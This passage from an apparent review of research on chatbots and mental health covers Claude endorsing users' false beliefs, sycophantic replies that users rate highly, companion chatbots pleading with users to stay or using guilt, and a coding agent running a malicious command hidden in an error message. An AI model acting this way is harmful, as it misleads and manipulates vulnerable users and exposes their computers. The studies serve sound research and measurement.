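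Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude, which they later regretted. One sign was a user saying "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

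To study the trend, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the high-risk topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise took months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic errors, users may have left fewer ratings about errors, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

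Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not to those in which they had acted and regretted it. So approval fell only when users noticed that something had gone wrong. Training on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, by the process described earlier for sycophancy.

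But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. That is better than rewarding them, but it doesn't reduce the model's existing tendency to produce them.

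### From conversations to users

Turning a rate per conversation into a risk per person requires assumptions, such as that conversations are independent. If someone has 200 independent conversations in a year, each with a 1 in 1,300 chance of severe reality distortion potential, the chance of at least one such conversation is 1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^200, or about 14%.

That would mean one regular user in seven has a severe conversation each year, which is almost certainly too high, because the conversations are not independent. Someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them will probably raise it again tomorrow, while someone who only asks for help with code may never have such a conversation. With the same average of 0.15 severe conversations per user per year, only 1.5% of users are affected if each affected user has ten, and only 0.3% if each has 50.

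When risky conversations are clustered among fewer people, each of those people is affected more. This may be worse overall, because harms such as delusions build through repetition. Most of the messages relevant to overreliance in the donated companion-chatbot transcripts described earlier also came from a handful of transcripts.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data can't show how many people were affected. To count people, a company has to link conversations by account, as it would to produce weekly user figures like OpenAI's. The most useful figures would be how many users have one such conversation in a month, how many have five and how many have 20. But linking conversations requires the company to keep a more detailed record of its most vulnerable users.

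### What Microsoft's detector measures

In 2026, Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft published a detector that checks only the chatbot's side of a conversation for eight risk factors. Four are claims by the chatbot to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. The others are pleading with the user to stay, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence, and helping the user invade someone else's privacy, which mainly endangers that other person.

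Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated them. For each factor, a program turned a written definition into 1,000 prompts and scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour. Chatbots gave 47,062 usable responses. A language model then judged each response three times for each of the eight factors, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

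The detector works in two stages. Software converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model for each factor uses them to estimate how likely the behaviour is. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of known cases. An LLM judge then checks only the replies above that threshold, and the detector flags a behaviour only if the judge also finds it.

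On held-out responses with human labels, precision averaged 0.86 and recall 0.76 across the eight factors. The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, so adding the cheap first stage removed some false alarms and led to only slightly more missed cases. It also cut calls to the judge by 97.1% on a sample of ordinary WildChat conversations.

The precision of 0.86 may not hold in live use, because the researchers deliberately included many positive examples in the test. Precision was about 0.76, with wide uncertainty, on excerpts from Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Role-play is a particular weakness because the training data excluded it. Companion chatbots often write stage directions, such as taking the user's hand, which a judge may label as a claim to have a body.

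The results on ordinary conversations are also puzzling. The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of WildChat replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. A detector that flags a reply only if the judge does too should flag no more than the judge alone, and chance variation between calls seems unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Neither number is a safe estimate of prevalence, and Akpinar and colleagues do not present either as one.

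The detector is more useful for finding patterns within a conversation. In the logs of delusional spirals behind DelusionEval, a chatbot that had just pleaded with the user to stay was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. All seven behaviours common enough to analyse tended to recur like this. A company could use this to distinguish a conversation with a single "I missed you" from one with many.

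Even a perfect version would measure risk rather than harm, because it includes no data on what happens to the user. It would also miss harms that involve none of the eight behaviours, such as those from wrong advice about chest pain. To show that a pattern of flags predicts harm, researchers would have to compare the pattern with independent measures of how users fare later. Akpinar and colleagues call this the most important next step.

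### Harm caused by AI or distress people bring to it

OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide mostly measure users' distress, whatever its cause. They would be the same even if ChatGPT had helped every one of those users. A woman who tells ChatGPT about her suicide plan and then calls her brother on its advice is counted the same as one whom it helps to write a farewell note. As OpenAI points out, mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some users of any product this large will have them.

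But the figures don't show that the chatbot was harmless either. It may have worsened some of these users' distress, and others may have been distressed without ever telling it. Comparing the figures with rates of mental illness in the population would not show whether the chatbot did harm, since a user with a diagnosis may ask it only about recipes all week.

The attachment figure is different, because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT without using it. Still, the user may have been lonely beforehand, and the attachment is a harm only if it makes their life worse. The disempowerment study comes closer to showing harm, because it found people who apparently acted on beliefs that Claude had endorsed, but some of those who ended relationships might have done so without Claude's encouragement.

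Companies could learn more from their logs by releasing a new model to randomly chosen users first. If signs of delusion became less common among those users over the following weeks than among everyone else, the old model had probably been contributing to delusions. Companies would have to count these signs in users' messages, not just assess the chatbot's replies, since better replies don't prove that users are doing better. The comparison would still show only how the two models differ, not how either compares with having no chatbot.

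### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's or Anthropic's estimates without the underlying conversations, which the companies have good privacy reasons not to publish. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames the gap in knowledge largely on the companies' deliberate secrecy. The prompts and rating criteria that Sharma and colleagues released help somewhat, because another company could use them to run the same analysis on its own chatbot. Researchers can also use public collections of conversations, as McBain and colleagues did, but people who agree to share their chats may avoid writing about their worst moments.

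A few outsiders have had closer access. In August 2026 the nonprofit evaluator Transluce announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce used this information to make its simulated users more realistic. It also released a dataset describing that use and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. Others can use the dataset to study what such conversations are like, but it is not an independent count of how often they occur.

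Testers can also check for missed cases by posing as users. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reports that it set up more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents, had testers explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and received no parental alerts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), reports OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert.

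If that is right, the alert system has poor recall for a teenager's first crisis. But a dozen accounts are too few to give a precise rate, and OpenAI may not use the same software for alerts as for its prevalence estimates. Independent clinicians could check recall more reliably by labeling random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations inside OpenAI's systems, then publishing the precision and recall without the conversations.

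## Experiments on what chatbot use does to people

Company logs and tests on models don't show whether using a chatbot leaves people better or worse off. To find out, researchers have surveyed users and run randomised trials, most of them on loneliness, attachment and social life.

### Why surveys can't settle the question

If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the reason may be that lonely people turn to chatbots. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Comparing only people who were equally lonely at the start of a study helps a little, but someone whose marriage fails halfway through may still become lonelier and chat more as a result.

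Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers toss a coin to decide who uses a chatbot, divorces, house moves and shyness will be about equally common in both groups. If one group is later lonelier by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what the researchers assigned.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If participants choose how long to chat, a link between chat time and loneliness is no better evidence of causation than a survey result. If every group gets a chatbot, the trial can show which chatbot is better for people, but not whether having one is better than having none.

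### Heavy use, which people choose for themselves

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab illustrates both limits. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a kind of conversation (open-ended, personal or impersonal). Personal conversations covered topics such as what the user felt most grateful for, and impersonal ones covered topics such as how historical events shaped technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

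The differences between the groups were small. People who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people 0.03 lonelier than open-ended ones but a little less dependent. So the more humanlike versions did not produce the greater dependence that many people would have expected.

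Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because the analysis held daily use constant. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 minutes with text. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and longer conversations do harm, the analysis leaves out that part of the voice's effect.

At the end of the trial, people who had spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and showed more problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28 minutes a day, so this result is a correlation even though the trial was randomised. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

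A longer study of companion chatbots has the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to keep doing so, and later confided in them more. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

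This link is very weak. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this link. (About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) The study also measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show which changed first. A student who moved away from her friends in the eighth month would have had less company, lower well-being and more reason to use a chatbot.

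Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who did return had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected only for the differences they could measure. Still, no trial in this field has lasted a year, and the study shows that many people stop using chatbots, as 108 of the 439 who returned had done.

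### Relief from loneliness, and how long it lasts

Several experiments have compared chatbots with alternatives and found that people often feel better right after using a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, with a human stranger, on YouTube, or alone with their thoughts. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It did not change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among people left alone with their thoughts.

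In another of their experiments, the same language model reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when the researchers told it to be a caring companion, but by only 2.1 points when they told it to be a formal assistant. Much of the difference seemed to come from whether people felt heard.

The researchers then had people talk to the companion for 15 minutes every day for a week. Loneliness dropped by about six points after a typical conversation, and on most days participants were less lonely afterwards than a control group that only filled in a questionnaire. Even brief relief is worth something to a lonely person, but the benefit did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell at least as quickly in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins supportive. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) calls the relief acute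 rather than durable.

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for a more lasting effect in 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting the chatbot improved students' mood more than keeping the journal did.

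Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain why it failed. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. A fellow student can also become a friend, and Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. She adds that the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and that most participants were not very lonely to begin with.

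The UBC researchers stress that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks AI companions might help isolated people, such as some elderly adults, more than they help students who are surrounded by other people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found neither harm nor benefit overall. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health at any point. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on a separate social health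 scale did not support this.

This result is reassuring only about large effects. With 155 people completing it, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but it would probably have missed an effect a quarter of that size.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a six-week trial that De Freitas cites. College students given a companion chatbot designed for wellness ended up less lonely than students given nothing, and they had better well-being and felt more connected to their university. The trial can't show how much of this came from the chatbot and how much from being offered any help at all, but it is a good reason not to assume that all companion chatbots isolate people.

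### When liking falls and attachment grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial by the UK's AISI that tested whether people lose interest in a chatbot if the comfort it provides fades. The researchers first identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming emotions or taking a personal interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model runs makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it more distant. The researchers could therefore set warmth like the dose of a drug, and participants could not easily change it through conversation.

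They gave 2,028 UK adults one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from very distant to very warm, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. Access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the distant ones. Attachment to the warm versions increased, however. Each week the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over the month, this sadness was about six points higher with the warm versions and grew faster with them,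 even as people felt less and less understood. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not have continued in a product they could keep.

At the end, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left (65.6 against 35.9 points). The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study whose participants had talked to the AI only once, so the goodbyes might reflect more than politeness. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Participants did not say goodbye to the warm versions significantly more often on average, because many also said goodbye to the most distant one. Of the people who said goodbye to the most distant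 version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the others.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became steadily warmer over that period. The typical 2025 model was closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to either extreme, so ordinary assistants may matter as much as companion chatbots in how attached people become.

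None of this measurably changed people's emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between the warm and distant versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. Because the trial was so large, this is good evidence that a month of added warmth does little to the average person. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people in the single-conversation study, which suggests that the difference was a missed benefit more than a harm.

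*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI's results as addiction-like because people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this combination in 23.0% of participants, and estimate that one more person develops it for every 23 who get a warm version of the chatbot instead of a distant one. However, "addiction" usually implies that people carry on despite serious damage, and the trial found no such damage. The trial shows that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. This attachment falls short of emotional reliance because people did not measurably lose anything by it.

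### What happens when people stop

These trials mostly gave a chatbot to people who had not asked for one. A deactivation experiment instead has existing users stop for a time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

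Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met people in person more often and felt more supported, but there was no significant effect on their working time or emotional state. Two weeks after the experiment, when everybody could use AI again, they were 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

This is surprising because 84.4% of the participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. A call to ask a sister how long to roast a chicken may move on to other things. But only 7.7% of the 14-day group's comments explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life.

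An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle to a point where 46% of people are less lonely and 54% are lonelier. On a 20-question scale with a standard deviation of ten points, it equals one point, such as one answer changing from "often" to "sometimes". If researchers picked one person at random from each group, the one who had stopped for 14 days would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if stopping did nothing. An average this small could still hide a large change in a few people. The same average would result if one person in 20 improved by two standard deviations and nobody else changed.

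The estimate is also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the experiment somewhat more sensitive, but chance often exaggerates small effects that a study only just detects. The result two weeks later is harder to interpret because only 442 people answered. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups by then, so if the benefit was real, it probably came from new habits, such as having lunch with a colleague, rather than from continuing to avoid AI.

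Payment complicates the comparison because people who kept to the rules earned $80 for 14 days but only $5.71 for one. The money probably didn't make the 14-day group less lonely, since it would probably also have improved their emotional state. A more serious problem is that the larger payment gave them more reason to stay in the study. About 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were those with the busiest social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

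The participants also selected themselves, since everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else to talk to might refuse. The results therefore apply best to people who can do without AI fairly easily. For heavily attached users, the experiment may understate the benefit of stopping or miss the distress that stopping would cause. Within the sample, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference.

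### Flattering advice and real relationships

Chatbots can also affect people's relationships by giving advice about them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair it than people who used a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would return to it. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason its users were less willing to repair the conflict.

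*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied how using a sycophantic chatbot affects people's later interactions with friends and family. In one of its five experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. People who have just been told they were right may see little point in calling a friend who might disagree.

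A three-week experiment tested the effects of repeated use. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, which may have made other people seem less special.

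A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so others should repeat the trial before relying on this result. In another study they ran, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. This appears to conflict with the 2025 experiments. The choice of comparison may explain the difference, since a chatbot that actively raises the other person's side could encourage people to reconcile in a way that a neutral one does not.

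Users may choose flattery even when they have alternatives. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

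| Trial | Chatbot use | Compared with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Caring companion | Questionnaire only | 7 days | Lower right after chatting, on most days |
| UBC | Supportive "friend" | One-sentence journal | 14 days | No difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT by voice | ChatGPT by text | 28 days | Slightly lower with voice |
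| Kirk and colleagues | Warm model | Distant model | 4 weeks | No discernible effect on social health, which included loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | Usual AI use, apart from one day | No AI | 14 days | Higher with usual use, by 0.10 standard deviations |

The measured effect of using a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Using one can be better than sitting alone and worse than texting a fellow student, so studies with opposite results may both be right. Trials that compare one chatbot with another can't detect an effect that all chatbots share. If every chatbot replaced a few conversations with people, AISI's warm and distant versions would both do so, and the trial would show no difference between them on this effect. Almost all the randomised evidence that AI use displaces time with other people therefore comes from the deactivation experiment.

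Researchers who measure loneliness minutes after a chatbot conversation tend to find relief, while those who measure it after several weeks mostly find little change. Both results could be true of the same person, who might feel better each evening without being less lonely at the end of the month. Friendships usually take longer than a month to lapse, so even the longest of these trials may have ended too early to detect lost friendships.

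The effects of chatbot use depend on the product. Two versions of one model differed only in their instructions, yet one was four times as good as the other at relieving loneliness. A wellness app that encourages students to join campus life, a romantic companion and a general-purpose assistant differ from one another far more than those versions did. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep users from leaving. Results from a well-behaved chatbot that researchers built themselves may not apply to those products.

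People who download Replika after a bereavement may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to try it. Trials that introduce a chatbot measure its effects on new users, while deactivation experiments measure what established users gain or lose by stopping. Neither result can substitute for the other, particularly if years of use have changed who people turn to for help.

Trials of this size also can't detect rare but severe harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 2,028 people would include one or two such users each week. Even if a chatbot doubled that number, researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance.

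## Learning from incident reports and users' own accounts

Harms too rare for a trial to detect often come to light because somebody describes one. A father talks to a reporter, a user posts on Reddit, or a family hands over chat logs. Such accounts can reveal a new kind of harm, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, which CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls citizen reporting. Anyone can submit a case, usually as a news article, but few people do, and most of them submit what they happen to read. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

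Someone submitting an article to the AI Incident Database enters its text, author and date. An editor then checks that the article describes a specific event in which AI played a part and somebody was harmed or nearly harmed (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). AI counts as having played a part if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The editor writes a summary of about 500 characters and records who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

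The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that is almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort AI stories into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Software then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and uses a model to determine whether to merge it with any of them.

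Suppose a man dies in March after months of talking to a chatbot, his family sues in August, and the company settles in January. The AIID's editors would attach all the news articles about these events to one incident. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, so it might list this death three times.

Neither database establishes what happened. The AIID's editors check that the sources support the summary, but they record allegations, and the OECD does not independently verify the news stories. The OECD's monitor also includes entries that do not describe single events. For example, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers an entire Danish study of psychiatric records. Under the AIID's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases is an "issue",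 not an incident.

### Turning a worry into a countable question

The worry that chatbots drive people to suicide is too vague to measure. Under Mengesha and colleagues' framework, analysts must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which event to count and over what period. Their example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a conversational AI system encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

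They first searched the databases. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but three of the 12 described safety tests and three were composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of a single case. One composite was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mainly because of two composites, the software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in 2025.

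The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

Even the rise from one to four does not show that chatbots became more dangerous, because many more people were using them. The researchers therefore estimated exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred. They estimated that weekly US users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week. Using OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

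| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Harms in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%. Under the framework, this trend is "mitigating". It would be "escalating" if the rate had risen too. When exposure falls, a trend is "concentrating" if the rate rises and "receding" if the rate also falls. The researchers have medium confidence in the result. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and no clear classification 31.6%.

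Medium confidence may be too high. The 0.15% comes from a single OpenAI estimate published in October 2025, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in users, not any change in how readily they confide. The rates of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also applied these rates to every other company's chatbots. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore largely restates OpenAI's own test results.

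### Why four harms and a million users can both be right

OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, while the cleaned count is four. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, and because most people who consider suicide do not die by it. OpenAI's estimate covers what users around the world write, regardless of the chatbot's reply or what happens next. The cleaned count includes only US cases in which someone came to harm and the press linked it to AI.

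Many real harms also never reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the cases reaching each of these six stages get through it. Four recorded harms would then represent 256 real ones. If only a fifth got through each stage, they would represent 62,500.

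Nobody knows what share of harms end up in incident databases, and the chance differs from case to case. A database is far more likely to include an American teenager's death that leads to a lawsuit than a delusion in a country whose news is not in English.

### What social-media posts add

People may post about a harm long before a journalist covers it. Rowe and colleagues could see the grief over GPT-4o's withdrawal within days, and their Reddit data showed another surge when OpenAI retired the model permanently in February 2026. Posts about security failures in AI agents also rose steeply in early 2026. In one case, a coding agent encountered an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer.

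The harm from GPT-4o's withdrawal was easy to detect because many people lost access to the model on the same day and knew why. A delusion, however, can build for months, and the person may recognise it only after recovering. Users' posts are therefore likely to give early warning of sudden harms but not of gradual ones.

The software that finds the posts also makes mistakes. When Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that their filter had accepted, only 70% described an AI harm. At that rate, over 170,000 of their 575,000 posts don't describe one, though a later sorting step may remove some of them. They report that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but their sample underrepresented rejected posts, which made up half of the sample and about nine in ten of all posts. Their figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts they checked was relevant. If the same share of all five million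 rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught about 80%, although one post is a very weak basis for an estimate.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Smaller forums are even more selective, but their posts can show what happens after a harm begins. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from two forums, one on AI's dangers and one on chatbot addiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about dependency and 153 as about relapse, recovery and support. Anonymity probably makes such posts more candid, but it hides the writers' ages and diagnoses. Most people who post about their own use on an addiction forum have already decided they have a problem.

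### What relatives and transcripts add

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 reports, but they agreed only moderately on which ones, because many accounts were brief.

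Relatives and friends reported isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often, by 38 points. This may be because people in a delusion seldom recognise it, or because families report the most severe cases. Relatives and friends also described a first episode of mental illness more often, by 27 points. Their form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so this difference does not establish that chatbots make healthy people ill.

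Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its excessively flattering GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory that April, but that growing use could also explain the pattern. The survey's timing may matter too, because the form opened in August 2025 and people were probably more likely to report recent harms. The researchers call their work "preliminary signal detection", meaning it identifies suspicions for others to test.

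A transcript shows what the chatbot actually wrote, which a distressed user may misremember and a relative may never have seen. Researchers can also replay it to newer models, as DelusionEval does. But transcripts take time to collect and analyse. Moore and colleagues began collecting theirs in September 2025, after newspapers had already described delusional spirals, and published their analysis the following March. According to Stanford's testimony to the Canadian Senate, only a few dozen people came forward, out of the hundreds or thousands who have probably had such experiences. Those who did had to recognise the harm, still have the logs and be willing to let strangers read them.

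### The missing evidence

Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of exposure. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports to the Human Line Project, but by Mengesha and colleagues' figures it also received roughly 60–75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services. The reports therefore give little reason to think ChatGPT is more dangerous per user than its rivals.

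*Medical records.* In the Danish study, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). Their search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients, including the 38 with potentially harmful consequences mentioned earlier. The search missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or did not write down the answer. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase in notes about potentially harmful use, but this may be because doctors are asking more often. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what.

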